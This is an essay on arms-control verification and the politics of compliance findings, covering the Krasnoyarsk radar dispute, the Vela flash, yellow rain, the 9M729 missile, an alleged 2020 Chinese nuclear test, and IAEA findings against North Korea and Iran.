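Vitaly Katayev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defence industry, wrote an internal note on the radar on 24 December 1986. In the note, which George Washington University has published in translation, he conceded that building the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because the antenna faced inland. He added that Soviet officials had told the Americans many times that the radar was for space, but that the Americans did not believe them.

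The note shows that someone close to the leadership knew of the violation almost three years before Moscow admitted it, but not who else read the note. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* describes Katayev's papers as copies of official documents and notes from the time, so the note is better evidence than a later memoir. Savel'yev and Detinov's account suggests that officials knew of the problem from the start. The government chose the inland site after much internal debate, and could use space tracking as a public justification.

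Eleven months after Katayev's note, six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, sent the leadership a paper on how to handle the dispute. George Washington University's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* reproduces it in translation. The officials put "violations" in quotation marks and called most of the American accusations biased. They also suggested that, as a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

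The Soviet Union kept defending the radar after at least some officials had privately accepted the American reading, partly because of the money already spent on it. In September 1988 the Soviet arms negotiator Viktor Karpov met William Burns, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, for breakfast in New York. According to Burns's account in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988), Karpov said that the Soviet Union had spent "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" and that there was considerable opposition in Moscow to any dismantling. Karpov also stressed that the decision to build the radar was made under Leonid Brezhnev, who had died in 1982.

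### The American radars in Greenland and England

The United States was replacing its old early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in Yorkshire, with large phased arrays. Neither place is on the edge of American territory, so Soviet officials countered that Article VI prohibited both new radars.

The United States replied that Article VI(b) limits only radars deployed "in the future". Both stations existed before 1972, and the United States argued that the treaty protected the sites as well as the equipment then on them. The new radars would continue the same early-warning work. The United States also said that the Soviet Union claimed the same right to modernise its own warning radars with phased arrays.

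This argument was reasonable, but the treaty text does not settle the question. Article VII expressly allows both countries to modernise and replace missile defence systems and their components. It does not mention early-warning radars, which suggests that the negotiators either thought permission unnecessary or did not give it. The United States also had to explain why replacing an old radar with a powerful phased array did not count as a new deployment.

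The Soviet complaint about radars inside the United States was weaker. These radars, known as PAVE PAWS, stood near the country's borders, but each covered 240 degrees, well over a half-circle, so the Soviets questioned whether they faced outward. The United States answered that the wide coverage reduced the number of sites it needed and that the treaty did not limit coverage.

The United States was open about the purpose of its radars at Thule and Fylingdales, so the two governments disagreed only about the law. The Soviet defense of Krasnoyarsk, however, depended on a description of the radar that Soviet officials did not believe. Even if the American radars were illegal, that would not have made Krasnoyarsk legal, so the Soviet complaint about them was more useful for bargaining than as a legal defense. Moscow proposed mothballing all three radars and dropping the complaints on both sides,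 but the United States refused.

### Whether to declare a "material breach"

By 1988 the United States had called the radar a violation for more than three years. U.S. officials then argued about whether to call it a "material breach", which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell) to President Reagan*, Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, passed on a staff paper explaining the legal consequences of that choice. The existing finding already allowed any response within the treaty's limits, but the United States would have to declare a material breach to suspend part of the treaty.

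Reagan's advisers debated this for 43 minutes on 6 July 1988. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, they first disagreed about whether an unfinished radar could be a material breach. General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the radar could not be a breach until it was "on the air", because nobody could know its characteristics before then. The State Department's legal adviser also thought the radar had to be operational. Attorney General Edwin Meese disagreed, comparing the Soviet Union to a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again but has still committed a crime.

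Meese's side had the better legal argument. The treaty restricted these radars because they take so long to build, and a rule that applied only once a radar was working would give no warning. The staff paper made this point too, and reported that most officials thought the construction already done was enough for a material breach.

The State Department's practical objections were stronger. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and Powell told the meeting that the government was "kind of short" of other military responses. Max Kampelman, an arms negotiator, called "material breach" magic words that would signal that the United States intended to withdraw. Herres thought the change would be hard to explain when nothing new had happened. He also feared that Moscow might dismantle the radar and then press Washington to dismantle the radars at Thule and Fylingdales. Defense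 Secretary Frank Carlucci answered that no future president would act if Reagan did not, and that "verification is worthless without compliance".

People did not split according to how strongly they believed in the violation. A later memorandum from Powell lists Ellis, who had first put the charge to Starodubov, among those opposed to declaring a material breach. Webster thought the radar was a material breach but took no position on what to do about it.

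Reagan decided not to make the declaration before or during the treaty review that August. On 8 August the White House warned, in a statement kept by the Reagan Library, that it would have to consider one if the radar remained. The Pentagon had until 1 November, a week before the presidential election, to produce a list of possible responses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 18 January 1989, two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time left to change the finding.

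### How the dispute ended

Published accounts disagree about the last two years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt in construction to October 1988. The correct date is October 1987, because Webster and Powell were both already describing the halt in July 1988. The same article reports that Moscow agreed in late 1988 to destroy the disputed parts of the radar, but Reagan's diary shows that the question was still open in January 1989.

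The Soviet offers improved gradually. In July 1988 Karpov publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. At the September breakfast, he proposed removing only the face of the transmitting antenna and using the rest of the site for space research. Burns doubted this plan because workers might quickly put the parts back. His rule of thumb was that restoring the radar should take at least as long as building a new one. The United States wanted Moscow to demolish both buildings and blow up their foundations.

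In September 1989, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the radar was for early warning and would be dismantled. He said the Soviet government had chosen its site for convenience and to save money. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, a station the size of the Egyptian pyramids, had been an "open violation" of the treaty, and that the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters" with it. Almost three of those years came after Katayev's note.

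Krepon attributes the change to Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons. Washington had refused to sign one until Moscow corrected the violation, and Gorbachev wanted the treaty more than the radar.

### Where the six years went

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | approval, September 1979 | first sighting, July 1983 | at most 3 years 10 months |
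| Interpretation | July 1983 | unqualified finding, February 1985 | 1 year 7 months |
| Political confirmation | February 1985 | Soviet admission, October 1989 | 4 years 8 months |

The detection stage came before the six-year dispute and was probably shorter than the table shows, because construction started some time after approval. Interpretation took 19 of the 75 months from sighting to admission, and political confirmation took the rest. The finding delay was therefore 19 months, or six if the "almost certainly" of January 1984 counts as a finding. The time after the finding was part of the response.

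Measuring the delay up to the Soviet admission is a strict standard, since an accuser can act without one. But the remedy in this case was to demolish a radar on Soviet soil, which required Soviet cooperation.

### Whether the delay mattered

The radar never operated, so the Soviet Union got no military use from it. In 1985 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Kenneth Adelman, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. In 1988 Herres said that even after switching the radar on, Soviet engineers would need time to calibrate it and connect it to other systems, and that the Soviet Union could "break out" of the treaty without it.

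The violation used up some of the warning time that the treaty was supposed to provide. In the mid-1980s, American officials expected the radar to start operating in 1987 or 1988, about eight years after its approval. The late sighting therefore left four or five years to respond, and the unqualified finding left two or three. William Graham, the president's science adviser, argued in 1988 that no number of inspections could restore the lost time.

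Soviet delays made up for it. Radar projects often ran late, and the stations at Pechora and Gabala had opened five years behind schedule. Moscow then stopped work at Krasnoyarsk, and by July 1988 American officials thought the radar was still three or four years from operating.

The United States had not used the extra time to prepare a response. Reagan asked the Pentagon for a list of options five years after the satellite found the radar. By then, the radar would have been working if construction had kept to the schedule that American analysts expected in 1985.

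## Political reasons to hasten or hold back a finding

A government that announces a violation has to respond or explain why it won't. Officials therefore have reasons unrelated to the evidence to announce a finding early, delay it or withhold it. These motives are hard to prove from outside, because a government waiting for better evidence looks much like one waiting for a more convenient moment.

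### Iklé on what follows detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate over a nuclear test ban focused too much on detecting violations. In a January 1961 article in Foreign Affairs, "After Detection—What?", he argued that a state would not fear detection if it expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article at length and asks how well its argument has held up.

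In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation study, Iklé listed the possible consequences of a detected violation. World opinion might turn against the violator, but he thought people would forget too soon for this to matter much. The injured country might impose sanctions, or decide that it had more important business with the violator. It might also restore its forces to what they would have been without the agreement. That would leave the violator no worse off than if it had never signed, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only a response that went further would deter violations, but it would require the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

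Suppose monitoring catches 90 percent of violations, but the injured country responds to only 30 percent of the detected violations. A cheater then faces a 27 percent risk of a penalty. If monitoring catches only half of violations but the country always responds to those, the risk is 50 percent. If the response only restores the earlier balance, better detection can reduce a cheater's expected gain but can't turn it into an expected loss.

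Iklé's argument also suggests why a government might avoid a finding. If officials do not intend to take on the burden of a response, announcing a violation shows that cheating goes unpunished, so they may prefer to call the evidence inconclusive.

Roberts was somewhat less pessimistic. By 2001 there were more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own commissions or inspectors, and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea in the 1990s. But treaties with many members had created a new difficulty, because a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states little in Iraq's.

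### Gallagher on adequate verification

Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argued that monitoring technology can't determine how much verification is adequate (summarised in Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Instruments have detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates, which narrow the range of reasonable positions, but political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

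In the test ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. If seismologists were left with 50 unexplained events a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven a 14 percent chance. Seismologists could calculate these odds but could not say whether 14 percent was enough. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

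Opponents of an agreement can also exploit real uncertainty. Daley's example is decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear test by conducting it in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that decoupling would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Another chapter of SIPRI's 1985 study describes governments demanding inspections that they expected the other side to refuse. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept.

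Gallagher's account applies to findings as well as treaties, but a critic can stretch it to call almost any finding political, because any decision under uncertainty involves a judgment about risk. Better evidence of political influence would be a conclusion that changed without new data, contrary results that officials withheld, or a document in which they recorded their motive.

### Who gains from an early, late or absent finding

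| Who | Tends to prefer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A government negotiating with the accused, or allied to it | A late finding or none | A charge could wreck the talks or oblige it to punish a friend |
| Opponents of the treaty | An early, strongly worded finding | A violation is a good argument for leaving |
| Intelligence agencies | A finding without details | Published evidence can reveal how they got it |
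| Allies who would share the cost of a response | A late or cautious finding | An open question postpones sanctions and new deployments |

Sometimes no finding is made at all, as with Russia's RS-24 missile. The 1991 START treaty barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of long-range missile, or from getting around this by renaming one. In 2007, Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with multiple warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. The United States "apparently made a political decision" not to pursue it. Instead, the treaty's joint commission agreed on ways to tell the two missiles apart, including a red-painted box on the front of the RS-24's container.

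That was a defensible choice, since both countries wanted to keep the treaty, but it left no violation on the record. Analysts who use official findings to estimate how often countries cheat will miss cases like this one.

A politically convenient finding can also be true. Podvig and Woolf point out that the Reagan administration accused Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar shortly after announcing its own missile defence programme, which was incompatible with the ABM Treaty. The charge helped the administration answer critics of that programme, and the Soviet Union later admitted the violation.

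A government's political motives should affect how far people trust its word, but not how they read a photograph or a seismic record. Suppose a disinterested government would announce a violation in 80 percent of the cases where one had occurred and 5 percent of those where none had. Its announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 16, enough to raise the probability of a violation from 20 percent to 80 percent. A government looking for a way out of the treaty might announce a violation in 95 percent and 40 percent of those cases. Its announcement would have a ratio of about 2.4 and raise the probability from 20 percent to only 37 percent. In the second case, outsiders would need to see the evidence itself.

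### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light from the region where the South Atlantic meets the Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces such a flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes that other evidence confirmed as nuclear tests.

The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, and both belonged to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. President Carter had several reasons to hope for an innocent explanation. Israel was a close partner and had just made peace with Egypt in a deal Carter had brokered. American law called for cutting off aid to any state that newly tested a nuclear device, unless the president waived the penalty. The Senate was also considering a new arms treaty with Moscow, and the treaty's critics would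 have used an unexplained explosion to argue against it.

Carter's science adviser appointed a panel of outside scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked it to consider whether the signal could have been a false alarm. The panel concluded in May 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed for the second flash in a way not normally seen in known tests. This suggested a source close to the satellite, such as debris from a tiny meteoroid striking it. Aircraft searching for fallout had found none.

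Other government scientists disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound recordings and concluded in June that an explosion had occurred near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of Africa. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency also thought a nuclear test was the more likely explanation. The White House released a version of the Ruina report that summer, but the navy's full study stayed secret.

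The technical doubt was real. The panel included respected physicists such as Luis Alvarez and Richard Garwin, and no document has shown that anyone told them what to conclude. The evidence of political influence concerns what the government told the public. On 27 February 1980, almost three months before the panel reported, Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a weapon. He published the entry thirty years later. The administration never accused anyone, and it gave the public the innocent explanation without presenting the strongest case against it or revealing that the president had recorded the opposite view.

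### Yellow rain

Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, had reported since the 1970s that aircraft were spraying a yellow substance that sickened and killed people. On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in a speech in West Berlin that the United States now had physical evidence of toxin attacks in South-East Asia. He linked the reports to the Soviet Union and its allies. Using such toxins would have broken a 1925 ban on chemical and biological warfare, and supplying them would have broken the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

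The physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. An American university laboratory had found three fungal poisons in them. Haig's officials still knew little about how often such poisons occur there naturally. They could have checked by collecting plants from places with no reported attacks, which would probably have taken weeks or months.

Later investigations weakened the charge. The yellow spots on many samples were largely pollen. Meselson, the biologist who later led the team to Sverdlovsk, and his colleagues identified them as the droppings of wild honeybees, and in Thailand in 1984 they saw a shower of such droppings. An American army laboratory found no toxins in dozens of samples, and British defence scientists found none either, though Britain did not disclose this until 1986. A US government team that interviewed refugees again between 1983 and 1985 could not confirm the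 earlier accounts.

Some of the uncertainty was real. People in the refugee camps were ill, and a negative test on an old leaf can't prove that no attack took place. The Sverdlovsk outbreak also gave American analysts good reason to suspect the Soviet Union of illegal work on biological weapons. No evidence has emerged that Haig's officials invented anything.

The stronger evidence of political influence is what officials did with the results. Haig announced the charge on the basis of one positive sample, at a time when the administration wanted to rally Western opinion against Moscow. The government kept repeating it after its own laboratory and interviewers had failed to support it, and much of their work became public only when outside researchers obtained the documents. The United States has never formally withdrawn the accusation.

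According to Roberts, the affair led many allies to conclude that the United States "could not be trusted to keep the evidence straight". Later American charges against Iran, and the 1998 bombing of a factory in Sudan that Washington linked to chemical weapons, added to these doubts. But Roberts notes that allies may find it easier to argue about American evidence than to agree to penalties, so their scepticism is sometimes self-interested.

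### The 9M729 missile and the protection of sources

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, after which each side had to rely on its own intelligence. Most of the dates below come from Podvig and Woolf. In January 2014, American officials gave The New York Times the date of the first tests.

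| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| As early as 2008 | Russia begins flight tests of the missile |
| 2013 | United States raises its concern with Russia privately |
| July 2014 | United States publicly finds a violation |
| Late 2016 | Treaty's commission holds its first meeting on the dispute |
| Late 2017 | United States publicly names the missile, the 9M729 |
| November 2018 | United States explains publicly how it broke the treaty |
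| 4 December 2018 | NATO foreign ministers endorse the finding; Washington declares a material breach |
| 2 August 2019 | Treaty ends |

The finding came up to six years after the first tests, partly for a sound technical reason. According to the United States, Russia first flew the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the missile from a mobile launcher, but only to shorter distances. Neither kind of test necessarily broke the treaty, so the United States had to show that both involved the same missile, which Russia apparently denied.

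Some Republicans in Congress suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a nuclear arms treaty that the Senate approved in December 2010. The administration certainly had that motive, but a few flights from a fixed launcher would not have supported a finding, and nobody outside the government can say when the evidence became strong enough.

The secrecy after 2014 is easier to document. Podvig and Woolf think it virtually certain that Russia knew which missile the Americans meant. They also think the United States had convincing evidence that the two sets of tests used identical missiles. The United States shared that evidence with some NATO allies, but never with Russia or the public. For years, its formal complaint to Russia left out the missile's name and the details of how the missile broke the treaty.

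The likely reason was to protect sources. If the United States explained how analysts matched missiles from two test series, Russia could work out which satellites, intercepted signals or informants had supplied the data. Russia could then cut off that information, and the United States would lose its view of the programme in dispute. Agencies often hold back because they have to weigh a lasting loss of intelligence against a diplomatic gain that may never come.

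Because the United States withheld its evidence, Russia could truthfully say it had not seen it. Russia also made its own accusations, including that American land-based missile defence launchers could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States apparently would not discuss remedies until Russia admitted a violation. *Politics of verification*, a World Policy Journal article from the Reagan years, described a similar effect of secrecy in American domestic debate. Because nearly all the relevant facts were secret, supporters and opponents of arms control could both exaggerate, and the public could not tell who was right.

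Allied governments moved slowly too. In July 2018, NATO leaders would say only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible" assessment. They were wary because the end of the treaty might bring new missiles to Europe. President Trump announced on 20 October that the United States would leave the treaty, and NATO fully endorsed the American finding six weeks later. By then caution could no longer save the treaty, and a split among the allies would have helped Russia. But the endorsement did not rest on loyalty alone, since the Dutch government had told its parliament in November that it could confirm the missile from its own sources.

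More openness might not have saved the treaty. Russia had complained about it for years, and the Trump administration was also sceptical of it. Secrecy clearly prolonged a factual dispute at a time when neither government was trying very hard to end it.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The American accusation of 6 February 2026 came a day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies" (Michigan Public, 2026) and urged Washington to renew its own commitment not to test.

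On the day of the speech, CTBTO said its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that later analysis had not changed that conclusion. Eleven days later, CTBTO disclosed the two small seismic events. The statements are compatible, because the events were too faint to identify, but someone who read only the first statement could easily have taken it as a refutation.

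American officials varied in how sure they sounded. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that on 17 February Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. Six days later, Yeaw called the event "probable". *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published on 17 February by PISM, a Polish research institute, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge.

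In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, but this is weak evidence against a test because the site is large and an underground explosion as small as the alleged one might leave nothing to see. They also found a magnitude 4.1 earthquake on the day of the alleged test, but it was about 200 kilometres away and probably unrelated.

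The charge became firmer. According to Liang, the August 2019 compliance report had said only that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. One explanation is political, since an administration that wants to resume testing benefits from showing that other countries already test.

Rodgers and Bermudez offer a technical explanation for the long delay. Between 2021 and 2023 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to learn what a small, concealed nuclear test would look like. The results may have helped analysts reinterpret data from 2020. If so, the delay reflected scientific work, and the government could support that account by publishing a comparison of the 2020 signal with the experiments.

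American scientists are still trying to improve their ability to detect underground nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration carried out another underground experiment with conventional explosives, according to The Straits Times (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the kind of testing that China is accused of. The experiment suggests that such tests are still difficult to identify, though it isn't evidence against the accusation.

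So far, the public record shows that the administration used the accusation politically, but not that politics changed what the analysts concluded. Earlier disputes make others less likely to trust Washington's claims. In 2020, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized that year's report for offering little evidence, just as the administration was abandoning several agreements of its own. In April 2020, two months before the alleged test, China responded to a summary of the report by saying it remained committed to the test ban treaty (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*).

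The two governments have since moved part of the dispute into private talks. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from September that described confidential discussions of China's arsenal and its compliance. In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cited a report that China had first suggested reciprocal visits and that the two sides had discussed visits to nuclear laboratories. Laboratory visits would do little to establish what happened in a tunnel in 2020, but they might make later disputes easier to settle.

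### Dissent, outside panels and evidence that others can check

Recording dissent is the easiest safeguard to adopt. An agency that disagrees with a finding states its reasons in the same document, so leaders can't mistake a majority view for a unanimous one. There is little evidence that recording dissent prevents errors. The State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme was in the October 2002 estimate and changed nothing, but it helped later inquiries establish who had been right and why. In the Vela case, officials outside a small circle could not read the opposing studies, so for years the disagreement did little to inform public debate.

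Outside panels have a mixed record. The panel on the Kara Sea tremor of 1997 allowed the CIA to drop a mistaken suspicion. The Ruina panel had equally distinguished members but did not settle its case, which was harder. Who appoints a panel also affects whether people trust its answer. The White House chose the Ruina panel and framed its question, which gave sceptics a reason to distrust an answer that suited the president.

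A panel appointed by both sides would avoid that objection. Daley proposes one for agreements on AI, whose members would have security clearances or be trusted by both sides. They would keep their methods secret but publish their conclusions and the range of uncertainty. They would also test evasion scenarios agreed in advance, disclose who funds the work and have other teams repeat it. Daley doesn't claim that such a panel would remove politics, and it would fail if the parties did not trust it with their secrets.

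The closest precedent for shared testing is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test ban treaty's monitoring system. Partly because that system exists, an organisation that neither Washington nor Beijing controls was able to comment within hours of the 2026 accusation. An agreement on AI would need its shared testing much sooner than the group achieved it.

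Releasing evidence has the most support from the cases, though the comparison is rough. At Krasnoyarsk, the basic facts were public and undisputed, which Podvig and Woolf believe helped bring about the Soviet admission. In the 9M729 dispute, the parties never agreed on the basic facts. But Gorbachev badly wanted another arms treaty and Putin did not, which may explain the different outcomes just as well.

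The Chinese case shows more clearly how useful even a small release of information can be. Once American officials had given a date, and then a time and magnitude, outsiders could search their own records. NORSAR published its analysis thirteen days after the speech. The analysis didn't confirm the charge, but it gave other governments a view of the evidence that didn't depend on trusting Washington.

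Governments can make this easier by planning for disclosure before a dispute begins. As soon as a secret source raises a suspicion, an agency can look for a second source it is willing to reveal, such as a commercial satellite image or a record from a shared sensor. This takes time and won't always work. The 9M729 finding, for example, depended on comparing missiles in flight, for which there may have been no public substitute. If an agreement provides for shared monitoring, the parties can at least arrange to own some of the evidence jointly from the start.

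## Getting a finding from an international body

A government that distrusts an accusation from Washington may accept the same accusation from an international body. That body usually takes longer, because it has to hear the suspected state's explanation and then get enough members to agree. The IAEA has gone through this several times. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. The IAEA calls these checks *safeguards*.

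### The Agency's route to a finding

The rules come from the Agency's Statute and from the safeguards agreement that each state signs. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which concerns North Korea, reprints the main articles. The usual order is:

1. Inspectors find an inconsistency between a state's declaration and their own measurements.
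2. The Agency asks the state for an explanation and for records that support it.
3. If the answers are inadequate, the Agency can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the state has not declared. The state has to agree to the extra access, but the Agency's Board of Governors can declare it "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay.
4. The Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, reports to the Board, which consists of 35 governments.
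5. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state is in non-compliance. No member has a veto.
6. The Board reports non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The IAEA's staff can report breaches, but only its Board can call them non-compliance, as Director General ElBaradei told a reporter in the *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran* (2005). The rules do not say how serious a breach must be to count as non-compliance. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* notes that the term's meaning was still disputed more than 35 years after the Agency adopted its model safeguards agreement.

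If the Agency cannot resolve its doubts, the Board can find that the Agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. This finding is weaker than non-compliance and requires no evidence that anything is missing. The Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, and may then report the matter to the Security Council, whereas it must report a finding of non-compliance. The state can't take the weaker finding to arbitration.

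How strongly the weaker finding suggests guilt depends on why the Agency could not check. In November 1993, Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA before he led the inspections in Iraq, stressed that the Agency had not accused North Korea of diverting material to weapons. The Agency could not rule out diversion either, mainly because North Korea would not cooperate, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. An innocent state would have had less reason to refuse, so the refusal was some evidence of guilt. The Agency's inability to check much of Iran's uranium since June 2025 is harder to interpret, because Iran shut inspectors out of the sites after Israel and the United States bombed them.

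### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May, North Korea declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium that it said came from a single operation in 1990. Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves radioactive waste. The composition of the plutonium and the waste depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so the two should match if they came from the same operation.

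Inspectors took samples of both the plutonium and the waste, and by July it was becoming clear that they did not match. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix said that the waste pointed to plutonium North Korea had not declared, and that the plutonium pointed to undeclared waste. He compared them to "two gloves which don't match". The samples also suggested several operations rather than one, but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

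The waste would be much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures, extracting 5 kilograms would leave about 1,000 cubic metres of waste. The United States gave the Agency satellite images of two possible waste stores, according to a UN account. Agency officials had visited one of them in September 1992, when their hosts told them it was a one-storey building. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, someone had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

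Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. The Agency had never carried out a special inspection of an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying both sites were military and that the Agency was using another country's information. Two further rounds of talks in January 1993 changed nothing, and on 9 February Blix formally requested special inspections. On 25 February, after seeing the satellite images in a closed session, the Board declared access essential and urgent and asked Blix to report back within a month.

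On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. Withdrawal takes three months, so the safeguards agreement still applied. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It also made the weaker finding that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons.

The Board could find North Korea in breach without deciding whether it had hidden plutonium, which nobody could determine. Every article that Blix listed as breached concerned cooperation or access. The agency had the right to ask for access, and North Korea had refused in writing, so nobody could dispute the breach.

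North Korea later complained, in a document circulated by the UN (1995), that Blix had demanded special inspections one day after his inspectors returned to Vienna, before they had begun to redo their calculations. The Agency had been asking about the mismatch since the previous summer, which weakens the complaint.

The quick finding did not bring North Korea into compliance. On 11 May 1993 the UN Security Council (1993) voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply. It imposed no sanctions and asked Blix to keep consulting with North Korea. North Korea was still declining important inspection measures in early 1996, according to the UN (1996), and later tested nuclear weapons.

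### Iran, 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building them was not clearly a breach, because the rules Iran then followed required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore had to find out whether Iran had used nuclear material without declaring it.

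On 10 November 2003, ElBaradei reported that Iran had failed over a long period to declare nuclear material, what it had done with the material, and where. That month the Board deplored Iran's "policy of concealment" but did not find Iran in non-compliance. Langenbach, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, points out that the Board referred only to breaches in its resolutions before September 2005.

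By then Iran was offering enough concessions to make waiting attractive. In December 2003 it signed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and began applying it without ratifying it. In November 2004 it suspended uranium enrichment while it negotiated with the European Union. In August 2005 it restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment, and on 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the Board based the finding on the failures that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003.

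By then the Board had known the essential facts for 22 months, and ElBaradei had just told it that Iran was making good progress in correcting the breaches. The new development was the restart, which ended a suspension that the Board itself called voluntary and not legally binding. In effect, the Board cited old breaches in response to a step that was not itself a breach, which gave Iran some grounds to call the finding political.

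Even then, the Board put off its report to the Security Council, "precisely to give time for diplomacy and negotiation", as ElBaradei told reporters. The Board reported Iran in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

### Iran, 2019 to 2026

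The later inquiry began when inspectors found particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared. The Agency eventually concluded that three sites had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. One of them, Turquzabad, had held leftover material or contaminated equipment from 2009 until it was removed in 2018. Iran cleaned up some locations and said it had declared everything.

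Particles can show that uranium was once in a place, but not how much there was or where it went. The Agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it hidden. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board passed five resolutions asking for answers. On 12 June 2025, it found that Iran was in non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iran reportedly responded by announcing a new enrichment plant (UN Geneva, 2025).

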